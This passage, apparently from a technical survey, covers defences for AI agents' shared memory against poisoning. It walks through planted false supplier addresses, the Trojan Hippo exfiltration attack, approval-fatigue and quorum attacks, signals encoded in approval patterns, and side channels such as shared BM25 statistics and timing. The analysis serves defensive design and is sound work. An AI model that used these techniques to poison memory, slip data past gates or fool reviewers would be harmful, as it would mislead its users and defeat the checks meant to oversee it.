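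1. A user who has approved an item agrees to share it. For everyone else it remains unapproved, and anybody who wants to use it must first approve it at their own gate.
2. Each of those approvals also counts toward a quorum for that tool. The system counts only a person's first decision on the exact text, and it requires approvals from several separate groups of users.
3. The system promotes an item only at the end of a waiting period. A single rejection during that period freezes the promotion.
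4. The next people who need the frozen item become its panel. Each sees the exact text, a warning that somebody disputes it and the reason given. In the standard settings, the panel has at most 31 votes. Twenty acceptances clear the item and 12 rejections remove it, so a full panel always reaches exactly one of the two results.

A cleared item still needs its quorum. The freeze is necessary because a plain count of approvals would favour a patient attacker. If reviewers miss poison 40% of the time, a poisoned item shown to about 20 of them should get eight approvals. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues that had no dispute process, a poisoned item became nearly certain to be promoted as more people saw it.

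Their Equation 1 limits the chance that a poisoned item gets promoted in one attempt:

$$P\le(1-q_{\text{pre}})^{N-f}+\sum_{h=m-f_s}^{k-f_s}\binom{k-f_s}{h}(1-q_{\text{pan}})^h\,q_{\text{pan}}^{\,k-f_s-h}$$

The first term covers promotion without a dispute. $N$ is the quorum, $f$ is the number of identities the attacker controls, and $q_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance that an honest reviewer rejects the poison. The second term covers a panel that wrongly clears the item. The panel has $k$ seats and needs $m$ acceptances, the attacker can fill $f_s$ of the seats, and $q_{\text{pan}}$ is the chance that an honest panel member rejects the poison.

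As an illustration of the first term with invented numbers, suppose that promotion takes 14 approvals, the attacker controls five identities, and honest reviewers each miss poison 40% of the time. The attacker supplies five approvals, and the other nine must come from honest reviewers who all miss it:

$$(1-0.6)^{14-5}=0.4^9\approx 0.00026,\ \text{or about } 0.026\%$$

### When reviewers make the same mistake

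Multiplying 0.4 by itself nine times is correct only if the reviewers' errors are independent, so that a reviewer still has a 60% chance of catching the poison after the others have missed it. If all nine rely on the same model and the text happens to convince that model, they all approve. The chance is then 40%, about 1,500 times as high. A little dependence is enough to do most of the damage. If the reviewers share a single verdict in one case out of ten and judge independently in the rest, the chance is

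$$0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.4^9\approx 4\%$$

Agents that read the same store can make largely the same errors. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave several agents access to one store that held a withdrawn company policy and its replacement. One agent carried out a task, and a second, which never saw the first one's proposal, answered a separate question about what the policy required. Each chose the unsafe action in about 44% of 810 runs. Both did so in 42% of runs, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent. A second opinion therefore added very little, because the agents used the same store and some combinations of model and scenario were harder than others.

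Jiang and colleagues calculated that correlated errors among reviewers raise both the risk of promoting poisoned items and the risk of removing good ones. They recommend reviewers who use different models and come from different groups of users. By the same reasoning, reviewers should consult different evidence, because ten employees who all check Norvale's address on the attacker's web page provide no more confirmation than one.

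### What the panel contributes to the risk

In their standard settings, Jiang and colleagues assume a quorum of 10, an attacker who controls two identities, one of which can sit on the panel, and reviewers who catch poison 60% of the time. The first term is then $0.4^8$, or 0.066%. The second term is the chance that at least 19 of the 30 honest panel members err, given that the attacker's member votes to accept. This is 0.83%, and the two terms add up to the paper's ceiling of 0.896% per attempt.

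The panel accounts for over 90% of this, and its term doesn't contain $N$. Doubling the quorum to 20 would lower the ceiling only to 0.83%. The same formula gives very different results when the reviewers get better or worse:

| Honest reviewers who miss the poison | First term | Panel term | Ceiling per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 0.066% | 0.83% | 0.896% |
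| 30% | 0.007% | 0.016% | 0.023% |

Jiang and colleagues also conclude from their simulations that reviewer quality matters more than quorum size. A very small quorum is still dangerous. In one set-up with weaker reviewers, raising the quorum from 3 to 14 cut the ceiling by a factor of 58 and required only 0.64 extra approvals from each user. Raising it further gains little. Approval fatigue is therefore a serious threat to a community gate too, because it lowers the catch rate, which affects the ceiling most.

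The ceiling held in five billion simulated attempts, including some that used nine strategies in which the attacker adapted to earlier results. However, the simulated reviewers had fixed catch rates, so these results test the rules and the mathematics but don't measure how good a company's own reviewers are. The number of attacker identities is also an assumption. If the attacker can register as many accounts as the quorum requires, the first term becomes 100% and the formula offers no protection.

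### Good items that the panel removes

Anyone can freeze an item by rejecting it, so a saboteur could easily block useful knowledge. To limit the damage, PerMIT keeps frozen items available to users who approve them for themselves, allows each user only a few open rejections at a time, and temporarily bars users from starting disputes if panels overturn their rejections unusually often.

Honest panel members can also remove a good item by mistake. Suppose they accept good content 90% of the time and the attacker's one member votes to reject. At least 11 of the other 30 members must then wrongly reject the item for it to be removed, which happens in about 0.01% of disputes if their errors are independent. But a panel of small models that reject a third of harmless content, about as bad as the worst verifiers described above, would remove a disputed good item around 40% of the time.

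### The live trial

Jiang and colleagues also let communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents build shared knowledge from simulated telephone support, with a quorum of 10. The researchers submitted 12 entries containing planted instructions through the normal route, and the communities promoted none of them.

Twelve entries is a small sample. Even if the true promotion rate were 20%, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 12 was promoted. The entries contained direct instructions, which reviewers can recognise more easily than a false but ordinary business fact. The trial also measured only promotion to the community's approved set, not whether individual agents had accepted an entry for themselves. Each community used a single model family for all its roles, so its reviewers probably shared blind spots.

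The approved knowledge raised scores on new tasks by 0.14 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.11 with Kimi K2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the four community sizes. GLM-5, which already scored 0.96, showed no measurable gain. In the largest communities, though, agents that received all the shared knowledge without approval did better than those that received only the approved part. With Sonnet they scored 0.88 against 0.80, and the differences were smaller with the other two models. The approval process held back some useful entries, at least when there were no attacks.

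A community gate suits knowledge that many people need and can judge from experience, such as which setting fixes a fault in a telephone. In a simulated community of 120 users, it saved each user 2.36 approvals, or 38%. It is a poor fit for Norvale's address because few people outside the furniture maker need the address, and those who do would have to phone Norvale, just as the colleague would. For an address on a first order, one careful call to a phone number from the contract is better than ten on-screen approvals.

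### Why deletion leaves so much behind

A gate will eventually approve something false. Suppose the colleague approves the false Norvale address in May, and in June Norvale asks why no order has arrived. Someone deletes the March note, but the same address may still be in the record of the May order, the skill for ordering from Norvale and a summary of one of the sessions.

The approval may also remain in force. In PerMIT, deleting the quarantined original does not remove the user's confirmed copy. When a community disputes an item it had promoted, the system suspends the community's approval but keeps individual users' approvals. In TMA-NM, promotion can only raise an item's authority. Its authorizations are single-use, so there is nothing to cancel once the software has used them, but a memory that two sources have promoted keeps its new status when one of them turns out to be wrong.

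*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark of what survives in summaries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues hid random codes in 50 sets of chat histories and had a memory system summarise each session. They then deleted the codes in different ways and asked the agent for them, both directly and through tricks such as a fake debugging command. Codes deleted only from the original conversation were still recoverable from the summaries in 21% of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. Without any deletion, the figures were 21% and 20%, so deleting the original had no detectable effect on recovery from the summaries.

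Three more thorough methods brought the figure to zero on both models. One rewrote the affected summaries from the cleaned conversation, one removed the code from every level of the store, and one replaced it everywhere with a marker. A random code or an email address is easy to find because it always looks the same. But a planted claim that Norvale prefers payment in advance can appear in a summary in entirely different words. Chen and colleagues point out that their test can't detect such paraphrases, and they didn't test caches.

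### Withdrawn items that recall still returns

Many memory systems keep outdated facts but mark them as no longer valid, which is called soft revocation. This makes it possible to reconstruct later what the assistant had in memory at a given time, but it works only if the system doesn't retrieve marked facts as if they were still valid.

Shen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee. Each system received a withdrawn policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a current policy that forbade it. An agent then asked an ordinary question and had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

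When the researchers explicitly marked the policy as withdrawn, Graphiti still returned it every time and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same when they turned off its filter for expired items. With these two configurations, agents chose the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Under its normal settings, Mem0 withheld the withdrawn policy, and LangMem and cognee didn't keep it.

The results were worse when the systems had to work out from plain text that one policy had replaced another. Mem0, LangMem and cognee didn't record the old policy's withdrawal in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't pass that record to the application, so the application can't filter by it.

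Shen and colleagues compared several remedies on the two configurations that returned the marked policy. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered unsafe actions only from 43% to 37%, because the text it received didn't show which fact was outdated. Checking the agent's chosen action lowered the rate to 18%. Filtering out marked items before they reached the model lowered unsafe actions to zero.

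An origin label would not have helped, because the withdrawn policy did come from the company. A divided store therefore needs a second label showing whether an item is still in force, and recall has to check both labels.

In another experiment on Graphiti, the filter failed once an agent had stored its decision to take the unsafe action as a new record. With the filter on, later agents working on related tasks still chose the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. The figure was 8% to 13% when the decision went through Graphiti's normal process for new information, which discarded most of these records. The assistant's record of the May order is of this kind, since nobody has marked it as withdrawn.

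For systems that expose no mark, Shen and colleagues built a guard that withholds the older of any two returned facts that contradict each other. It caught only 4 of 14 withdrawn records on Zep, and on some systems it also withheld current facts. The guard would be risky in a store that attackers can write to, because if it compared verified items with quarantined ones, it would treat a newly planted false address as an update and withhold the real one. It should compare verified items only with each other.

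### Tracing and recalling a bad item

The simplest way to undo the planting is to restore a copy of the whole store from before it happened. For the furniture maker, that would mean returning to March and losing everything employees have saved since. It also requires knowing when the planting happened. Usually it makes more sense to remove the bad item and everything derived from it, which is possible only if the system has recorded the sources of each item, the approvals, and which items it recalled for each action.

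Let $S(d)$ again be the set of items that went into item $d$, and let $T_0$ contain the bad item. The trace grows step by step:

$$T_{i+1}=T_i\cup\{d:\ S(d)\cap T_i\neq\varnothing\}$$

The trace is complete when a step adds no new items. In a trace that starts from the March note, the first step adds the record of the May order and any summary that used the note, and the second adds the ordering skill. If the system recorded sources only by session, the trace also includes unrelated items, such as the remark about weekday deliveries.

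The whole recall could go as follows:

1. Block the bad item from recall and suspend every approval of it, before anyone investigates. The block has to apply to every agent and every search, because Shen and colleagues found that agents that read without the filter remained exposed.
2. Find where the item came from. If it was a web page, add everything else the system saved from that page to $T_0$.
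3. Build the trace through both parts of the store, including summaries, learned skills, startup files, other agents' notes and exports to other products. Block what it finds.
4. Search for the false value itself, including different spellings and rewordings. This catches copies whose source links are missing, such as an address that somebody pasted into the contacts database.
5. Go through the approval log and cancel each approval that covers a text in the trace. This includes users' own confirmed copies, unused authorizations and community promotions. Where two sources had to agree, correct the one that was wrong and check what else it helped to promote.
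6. Delete the derived items that have no other value. Write summaries and skills again from the sources that remain, and put the new versions through the gate, since the old approvals applied to different text.
7. List the actions that used an item in the trace, and deal with their consequences. The furniture maker has to contact Norvale, place the order again and find out what the stranger learned.
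8. Keep a record of the withdrawn value where the main model can't recall it. The write and import software can check new items against that record, so that a restored backup or another visit to the same page doesn't bring the address back unnoticed.
9. Ask the assistant the questions that used to retrieve the bad item, through each kind of search. Lift the block on the rebuilt items only when neither the false address nor a paraphrase of the claim comes back.

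## What can still get through in displays, decisions and answers

Somebody has to look at a quarantined item to judge it, and an attacker can mislead whoever looks. When a colleague at the furniture maker searches for Norvale's contact details, the false address may appear in a list of unverified results. When the assistant tries to use the address, the gate displays it for the colleague to accept or reject, and the assistant then receives the decision. A divided store needs these channels, but it can limit what passes through them.

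Jiang and colleagues prove that in their formal model of PerMIT, quarantined content can influence the protected model only through such displays and decisions. They call this Reasoning Integrity. Action Integrity covers only the values that reach sensitive tools, so it does not rule out that the attacker influenced the choice to use a tool.

### The Reasoning Integrity theorem

The theorem compares two runs of the system. In one, the quarantined set is $Q$, which might contain the false Norvale address. In the other it is $Q'$, which might not. The verified set $V$ and the user's typed requests $x$ are the same in both. Let $\text{DT}$ be the display transcript, a complete record of what the software showed the user and what the user decided. Let $B$ be the protected model's behaviour, meaning the operations it chooses, the tools it calls and the replies it gets. Then

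$$\text{DT}(V,Q,x)=\text{DT}(V,Q',x)\ \Longrightarrow\ B(V,Q,x)=B(V,Q',x)$$

Plain noninterference would require equal behaviour in every case. Reasoning Integrity requires it only when the two transcripts are equal.

The transcript includes every list of candidates with its previews, the exact text in each approval request, the source information beside it, and each selection, acceptance and rejection. The transcript must include rejections because they change what happens next. If a user rejects a text on Monday and accepts it on Friday, the model may behave differently between those days than if the user had accepted it on Monday.

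The theorem has five conditions:

- Same starting point. Both runs begin with the same readable memory, the same logs, and the same history of operations, replies and decisions.
- Same typed input. The user types the same words at the same steps. Pasted text, tool results and the quarantined reader's output may all differ.
- Same randomness. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs can differ by chance. The theorem compares runs that use the same random choices, and it holds for any sequence of them.
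- Same schedule. Typed input and operations come at the same steps, and both runs have the same number of steps. Clock time is outside the model.
- Working software. Labelling, storage and the gate's display must all work correctly, as for Action Integrity.

Unlike Action Integrity, the theorem doesn't require the user to decide wisely. If the user accepts the false address, the acceptance is in the transcript and the theorem still holds.

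The proof compares the two runs step by step. At the start, the protected model has the same information in both, so with the same random choices it picks the same operation. If that operation displays nothing, the model receives a fixed acknowledgement or error, a handle numbered according to the model's earlier operations, or text from the readable store, and none of these depends on the quarantined content. If the operation displays something, equal transcripts mean the user saw the same text and made the same decision, so the model again receives the same reply. The model therefore starts the next step with the same information in both runs.

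In the Norvale case, the assistant searches the quarantined set in May and receives the same handle whether or not the false note is there. The two runs first differ at the gate, which displays the false address if the note is there and a fixed message that there is no value if it isn't. The theorem guarantees nothing after that point, and the order may go to the stranger in the run with the note but not in the other.

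Any difference in the protected model's behaviour therefore comes with a difference in the transcript. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of visibility that doesn't rule out manipulation. An investigator can use it to find the display through which an attack passed. It helps the colleague less, because the colleague sees only one of the two runs, where a plausible address appears on the screen with nothing to compare it to.

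People will also retype quarantined text they have read, and the condition about typed input doesn't cover this. Suppose the colleague reads the false address in a list of unverified results and types it into the next request. PerMIT treats typed text as trusted at every sensitive tool, so the order goes out without another approval. The theorem takes typed input as given, so it doesn't count this as influence from quarantined content. If the colleague had pasted the address, the software would have labelled it untrusted. The software could compare typed values with quarantined text recently on display and ask for approval when they match.

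### What each decision tells the model

When a user rejects a text, PerMIT withholds the text from the protected model but reports the rejection. The report alone can be enough to steer the model. Suppose a competitor of Norvale publishes several absurd ordering addresses under Norvale's name. The user rejects each one, which leaves the model without a usable address, so it suggests another supplier, to the competitor's benefit.

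Several decisions together can carry a longer message. Ten acceptances or rejections can form 1,024 different patterns, as can ten yes-or-no answers from the reader in FIDES. An attacker could plant ten notes, some that look like ordinary telephone numbers and others like obvious commands, and predict which ones the user will accept. The pattern could then identify one of 1,024 suppliers. However, a model that has never read the attacker's instructions has no reason to decode the pattern, so the more likely danger is that one or two rejections push it towards an obvious alternative. An acceptance also carries much more than one bit, because the model can then read the approved text.

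PerMIT reduces the number of patterns when it processes items as a batch. The user sees every item, but the model receives a single acceptance if the user approves all of them and a single rejection otherwise. A batch of ten then has two possible outcomes instead of 1,024. However, rejecting one item also blocks the other nine.

Decisions also limit PerMIT's claims about data leaving the company. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can write a different web search in response to a decision, and that someone who sees the search may infer the decision from it.

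### What appears on the screen

A list of unverified search results gives an attacker the most opportunity to mislead, because it shows text the attacker wrote. Planted results can push better ones down the list, or supply a phone number where an accomplice will "confirm" a false address. An "unverified" label does little to help if the employee treats that phone call as the verification. The display can show results as plain text without working links and tell the employee to use contact details from a verified record.

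PerMIT's approval screen shows the exact text with two separate zones. One holds facts that the software confirms, such as the channel, the label history, the time and the result of any signature check. The other holds claims from the untrusted content, such as a sender's name or a subject line, marked as unverified. A web page that calls itself "Norvale accounts department" can therefore put that name only in the claims zone. An attacker can still influence the facts by choosing when to send a message, which determines its timestamp. A planted address can therefore truthfully appear as the most recent one.

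The quarantined reader may also write short previews to help the user choose among candidates. If planted text has misled the reader, it might write a preview that describes the false address as "checked against the contract". PerMIT keeps previews off the approval screen and gives them no authority, but the colleague has already read them by the time that screen appears. Fixed fields can't replace the reader's prose when the item to approve is a summary. Jiang and colleagues assume that the user checks such a summary against its cited sources before approving it for reasoning.

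Citations also need checking, because a misled reader can cite a real document for a false value. For an email address, the software could search the cited item for the exact characters and display the result as a fact. This search would expose a false address attributed to the contract archive. It would not work for a paraphrased claim, such as "Norvale prefers payment in advance", so the citation should at least open the passage it refers to.

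Suppose next that the company has verified Norvale's real address and the assistant saves a web page with a different one. A notice of the conflict could prevent a mistake or alert the company to a real change of address. But it also lets an attacker cast doubt on a correct record at will, which might lead the colleague to hold back an order or replace the correct address. The notice can use fixed wording, such as "An unverified web page gives a different address", and the verified address should stay in use until somebody checks. The notice should go to a person and not to the main model, because an attacker could trigger it to send the model a signal.

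In Louck's tests, the rule that stood in for lineage systems also checked whether values conflicted with a trusted register. It stopped every attack in which the planted text contained forged signs of approval. It did not reduce the success rate of Trojan Hippo, a published attack in which a planted memory later makes the agent send private data to an outsider. That rate stayed at 78.5% because the register had no entry that the attacker's address could contradict. A company placing its first order with Norvale may also have no register entry to check against.

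Counts can also mislead. An attacker who plants 400 notes can make a short list of waiting items long, and a hurried employee may approve them in bulk. Counting websites instead of notes would reduce this problem, at least until the attacker used more websites. A count can also give a model a lot of information, since a number from 0 to 1,023 distinguishes as many cases as ten yes-or-no decisions. PerMIT shows the user the size of a batch on its first page but never gives the protected model that number or the number of pages.

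The model can learn from a "not found" answer whether the quarantined set contains anything on a subject, and an attacker can change that answer by planting a note. A misled reader can also cause a "not found" by leaving out the real address. PerMIT hides from the protected model whether a search found anything. An empty search returns an ordinary handle, and if the model passes that handle to a tool, the user sees a fixed message and the model receives the same rejection as if the user had refused. The drawback is that the model can't tell whether to reword its search or accept that the user said no. Attackers can't manipulate a "not found" from an exact search of the verified set in these ways, because nothing in quarantine affects it.

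### Whether to protect answers as well as actions

Louck disagrees with Jiang and colleagues about how much of this influence a defence should block. TMA-NM restricts actions but lets the main model use untrusted memories in an answer, with their source displayed. Louck reports that answer bias stayed high under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, but gives no figure. PerMIT withholds the untrusted text from the protected model until someone approves it.

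Louck's choice keeps the assistant useful for research. An employee can ask it to compare 12 hinge suppliers, and it can read all 12 websites and answer without needing approval. But a supplier that plants praise for itself may be ranked first. The marketing prompts that Microsoft found aim at this kind of bias. A rule about payments and settings doesn't stop them, because the harm comes from the recommendation itself.

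A biased answer can also lead to an action if a reader acts on it, or if it influences a choice that the action check doesn't cover. Suppose an attacker plants a note saying that Norvale has closed and recommending a rival that the company already buys from. Two trusted systems may confirm the rival's address, so TMA-NM would probably allow the order even though the rival was chosen because of the attacker's note.

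Louck notes that a main model that reads untrusted text could also piece together a recipient's address from fragments in several memories. TMA-NM keeps the untrusted label if the fragments pass through tool inputs it tracks, but may lose it when the model combines them in its own reasoning. In PerMIT, unapproved fragments never reach the protected model, and an address combined from approved ones needs its own approval.

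For the 12 supplier websites, PerMIT requires either approvals or another way of answering. The quarantined reader could write the comparison, and the software could show it to the employee without the protected model reading it. This keeps the attacker's claims out of the protected model's plans, but the employee still reads a comparison written by a model that was exposed to all of those claims. If the employee approves the comparison for reasoning, any bias in it can carry over to the protected model. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't claim that PerMIT makes recommendations unbiased.

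Withholding the text seems to help against harmful actions even when nobody reviews carefully. Jiang and colleagues ran the Trojan Hippo attack on four models with a gate that accepted every request, and success rates ranged from 0% to 10% across the models. The attack succeeded in 80% of tests on one of these models with an ordinary retrieval memory and no defence, although the two set-ups were not the same. The attack is designed to send data out, so these results don't show how much PerMIT reduces bias in answers.

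TMA-NM seems the better fit for a research assistant whose readers compare sources and make the final decision. PerMIT fits an agent that sends orders or changes accounts, especially when it needs only a few outside facts and uses them repeatedly. PerMIT is also safer where people tend to follow answers without checking them, provided that whoever gives the approvals does check. The furniture maker could reasonably use TMA-NM to look for suppliers and PerMIT to order from them.

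### Quarantined and private content on its way out

An assistant can also harm the company by sending stored text to someone who shouldn't have it. *SPA* (2026), which deals with agents that keep memory between requests, bases its rule for outgoing data on Bell–LaPadula, the older secrecy model that Biba reversed. Sensitive data must not flow to a destination that lacks permission to receive it. The labels "verified" and "quarantined" can't enforce this rule, because they record who vouched for an item. The furniture maker's customer list may be verified but still private, so the system needs a separate label for secrecy.

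Tools that appear only to read can send data out. A search query goes to the company that runs the search engine. Opening a web page sends the page's address to the server's owner, and that address can have stored text added to the end.

Under PerMIT's "no silent resolution" corollary, quarantined text that nobody has ever approved can enter a search query, a web address, a file path or any other tool argument only if the user accepts that exact text for that tool in that call. For example, a private contract in quarantine can't leave through a web search unless someone has seen and approved the text that leaves. The protected model can't get around this by paraphrasing or encoding the text, because it has only a handle to the text, not the text itself.

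The corollary stops applying once the user approves a text for any purpose, and it doesn't cover what the user types. If an employee types a customer's phone number, the model can use it in a web search, and can pass it to any sensitive tool whose other arguments are also typed or approved. PerMIT's optional checks only partly reduce this exposure. One requires approval the first time a typed value goes to each sensitive tool. Another adds approvals for searches and other data tools, but still lets exact typed text through.

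Replies need their own rule because the corollary covers only tool calls. Displaying a quarantined contract to an employee who is allowed to read it is harmless, but a chatbot that displays it to a customer has disclosed it. Some interfaces load images in a reply automatically, so an image address can carry private text to an outside server before anyone clicks. The software should either treat the image request as a tool call or not load the image.

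*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate language model to check outgoing text. The checker receives the protected records and the proposed output, and returns either SAFE or BLOCKED. It should return SAFE only if the output is unrelated in meaning to every protected record. The paper reports very low leakage, and attributes this partly to the narrow task and partly to software outside the model that tracks which data is sensitive. It acknowledges that the checker's mistakes could still leak private data. Such a checker can detect a reworded secret that an exact comparison would miss, but an attacker who influences the output also influences part of what the checker reads.

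*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, gives such classifiers less power. They can block a release or refer it for further review, but they can't approve one. Each approval works only once and covers a specific sender, destination, text and set of source versions. That would stop separate approvals from combining to send the customer list to a supplier, as they can in PerMIT. For private data, the extra approvals seem worth the trouble. But Agent libOS can't control what the recipient does with the data after delivery. If the accountant's assistant saves the customer list, the furniture maker's labels and approvals won't apply to that copy.

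## What can still get through in errors, timing, rankings and caches

Besides the routes designers build on purpose, such as displays, decisions and outgoing messages, quarantined content can affect a system through unplanned routes, which security researchers call side channels. For example, the verified and quarantined sets may share a word count, an error message may appear only when a certain note is in quarantine, or a search may take longer because of that note. To find such routes, a designer can check whether each result would be the same if the quarantined set were empty.

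Different side channels threaten integrity, confidentiality or availability (users' ability to get what they need from the system). Researchers have measured several of them on search engines and model servers that many customers share. Nobody seems to have measured them on a store divided into verified and quarantined sets, so for such a store the threats below are inferences.

| Route | What it threatens | Basis for the inference |
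|---|---|---|
| Shared word statistics | Integrity and availability; confidentiality if users see scores | The ranking formula; attacks on shared search engines |
| Vector clusters, deduplication, rerankers | Integrity and availability | How these methods work |
| Storage limits | Integrity and availability | Analysis of PerMIT's design |
| Item numbers and error messages | Integrity; confidentiality if an error quotes text | Analysis of PerMIT's design |
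| Delays | Confidentiality; availability if a search never ends | Measurements on shared hardware |
| Key-value caches (a model's saved calculations) | Confidentiality; integrity under some kinds of reuse | Measurements on model servers |
| Response caches (saved answers) | Integrity and confidentiality | How these caches work |

### Word counts shared by both sets

Many keyword search engines rank documents with a formula called BM25. It gives each word in the query the weight

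$$w=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the index and $n$ the number that contain the word. Rare words get higher weights because they narrow the search more. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains, adjusted for how often each word occurs and for the document's length relative to the average.

Suppose the furniture maker has 1,000 verified documents and 10 of them contain "Norvale". The word's weight is 4.56. An attacker then gets 500 web pages containing the name into quarantine, which shares the same index. Now $N$ is 1,500 and $n$ is 510, so the weight falls to 1.08.

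The search returns none of the 500 pages, but the ranking of the verified documents can change. Suppose a colleague searches for "Norvale order". Another 50 verified documents contain "order", none contains both words, and the documents are otherwise alike. Before the attack, "order" has a weight of 2.99, and the ten Norvale documents rank first. If the planted pages avoid the word "order", its weight rises to 3.39 and the 50 "order" documents rank first, so an assistant that retrieves only the top five results gets nothing about Norvale.

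The attacker needs only 41 planted pages to flip the order, not 500. Both weights use the same $N$, so the order flips as soon as more documents contain "Norvale" than "order". In practice the effect would usually be smaller because many documents contain both words. Filtering before ranking keeps planted notes from crowding out verified ones, but it doesn't prevent this flip if the engine has counted words across the whole index.

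A minimum score can make the problem worse. If recall ignores anything that scores below 2, it returns a verified document before the attack but not after it, when that document is of average length and contains "Norvale" once and no other query word. The assistant would then report that the company has no verified address for Norvale.

Wang, Grubbs and colleagues exploited such statistics in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017). Search services kept many customers' documents in one index and filtered each customer's results, but the scores still depended on everyone's documents. From the scores, the researchers could tell whether other customers' documents contained a particular word. They demonstrated this in controlled experiments on services including GitHub. Their attack breached confidentiality, whereas in the Norvale case the same statistics let planted text affect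 the ranking of verified text.

The remedy is to compute $N$, $n$ and the average document length from the verified set alone. A separate index for verified items normally does this automatically, which is another reason to prefer it to one index with a filter.

### Clusters, duplicates and second rankings

Some vector indexes group similar vectors into clusters and search only the few clusters closest to the query. The software places the cluster centres according to the vectors it has when it builds the index. If these include a thousand planted notes about Norvale, several centres may move towards that subject, and the one verified note about Norvale may end up in a cluster that the search skips. Other indexes compress vectors using patterns learned from the whole collection, so planted items can slightly change the distances between verified ones. The company should build either kind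 of index from verified items alone. If it has only a few thousand, it can use exact search instead, which doesn't learn anything from the collection.

Deduplication can hide a verified item. Suppose the assistant saved a web page with Norvale's real address in March, and in June an employee types in the same text. A store that removes duplicates across the verified and quarantined sets may keep the older copy and discard the employee's. The address then exists only in quarantine, where recall can't find it. Merging near-duplicates is riskier, because if the merged item takes the higher label, the web page's other claims could become verified too. Software should therefore remove duplicates only within each set.

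Comparing items across the two sets would also cause problems at the gate. Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason PerMIT requires approval of a handle even when the hidden text matches something already approved. Otherwise, whether the gate requested approval would depend on text the protected model can't read, and a tool call could go through in one run and stop in another with nothing on the screen to explain the difference.

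A reranker is a second model that reorders the top search results. If it reads all the candidates together, a quarantined candidate can affect how it orders the others, even if the software removes that candidate afterwards. An attacker could also plant an instruction to the reranker in the quarantined text.

Some systems that combine keyword and vector search have the same weakness even without a second model. They rescale each list of scores so the best result gets 1 and the worst gets 0. One planted page with an extreme keyword score squeezes the verified documents' keyword scores together, leaving their order to depend almost entirely on the vector scores. Removing quarantined items before any rescaling or reranking prevents both problems.

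### Full stores, item numbers and failed searches

Jiang and colleagues' proofs assume unlimited storage, but a real store fills up. If the main model is told when the quarantined set is full, an attacker can trigger that message by publishing longer pages. The model might respond by deleting useful memories or by no longer saving anything. Jiang and colleagues make it a condition of using PerMIT that the software evicts quarantined items silently when it enforces a limit and never shows the main model an error. If a company lets quota errors through, the proofs no longer apply to its system.

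Silent eviction protects integrity but can reduce availability. An attacker could flood the quarantined set until the software evicts the contract archive's note with Norvale's real address while it is still waiting for approval. A separate limit for each source would reduce this risk, and an administrator can see the evictions in a log that the main model can't read. The verified set also needs its own reserved space. Otherwise, a flood of web pages could fill a shared disk and prevent an employee from saving a correct address.

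Item numbers can reveal how much the system has captured. PerMIT numbers endorsed items separately, but the model could still look up numbers in the untrusted sequence. If a request for untrusted item 37 returned a handle when the item existed and "no such item" otherwise, the reply would depend on how many items earlier pages had produced, which the people who wrote those pages can influence. PerMIT gives the same opaque reply in both cases. It also acknowledges every deletion the same way, whether or not there was anything to delete, and the owner can look up the real outcome in the audit log. Row numbers in ordinary software often reveal such counts, so the model should not receive those either.

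A search can also fail, perhaps because a document is too long or planted text has disrupted the quarantined reader. If the model can distinguish this failure from an empty result, whoever wrote a page can choose which one the model receives. After a failed memory search, an assistant might search the web instead, which could bring the attacker's page directly into its context. PerMIT returns the same reply for a failed reader, an empty result and a number that matches no item.

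Many ordinary programs write error messages that quote the input that caused the error. A message such as "could not parse" followed by the first line of a web page puts quarantined text directly into the main model's context. The software should give the model only fixed error messages and write the details to a log. The log then contains quarantined text, so a debugging assistant should not treat it as trusted.

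### What delays reveal

Jiang and colleagues state that timing and termination lie outside PerMIT's guarantees. The protected model can't read a clock through the memory interface, because no reply contains a time or a count of steps. If the model looks up the time with a tool, the answer goes into the untrusted store like any other tool output. An outside observer can still measure how long the system takes.

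A company can easily expose search timing to the main model by accident. If its software puts the current time at the top of every message, the timestamps show how long the last search took, and an attacker can lengthen that search by planting more text. A timeout message has the same effect. In both cases quarantined content has reached the model's context through a number or an error, which again threatens integrity.

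The outside observer matters most for a system that strangers can use. Suppose a customer asks a support chatbot about a named person, and the chatbot searches a quarantined set of old complaints. Even if the reply reveals nothing, a longer wait may suggest that the chatbot found something. The software could deliver every reply after a fixed time, but then every reply would take as long as the slowest permitted search, which would be a serious nuisance for a chatbot, though only a small one for quarterly hinge orders.

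The reader also needs a time limit, because planted text might keep it running indefinitely, leaving the colleague waiting for an order that never goes out. When time runs out, the software can stop the reader and return the usual handle for an empty result. This keeps the assistant available, though the attacker can still make the search fail.

Some timing channels arise in hardware that the store's software can't control. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied servers that give each customer a separate graphics processor. The processors still share the server's main memory, so heavy use by one customer slows the others' reads. By timing only its own reads, an attacker could rank another customer's model outputs by length almost perfectly. If the model's refusals were brief, the attacker could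 also tell them from answers, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

These attacks need a victim that writes to main memory continuously. They completed on only about two thirds of fresh victim processes, and a realistic server set-up with irregular traffic leaked nothing measurable. Placing customers on separate memory controllers removed nearly all the signal. The attacks threaten confidentiality, but for most companies the risk is remote compared with that of an error message that quotes a web page.

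### When a model's saved calculations carry other text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and uses them when it processes later tokens. Servers save these numbers in a key-value cache to avoid processing the same text again.

The numbers a model computes for a token depend on all the text before it, so servers normally reuse them only when a new request begins with exactly the same text. This kind of reuse can't bring planted text into a clean context, because the new request would already have to contain the planted text.

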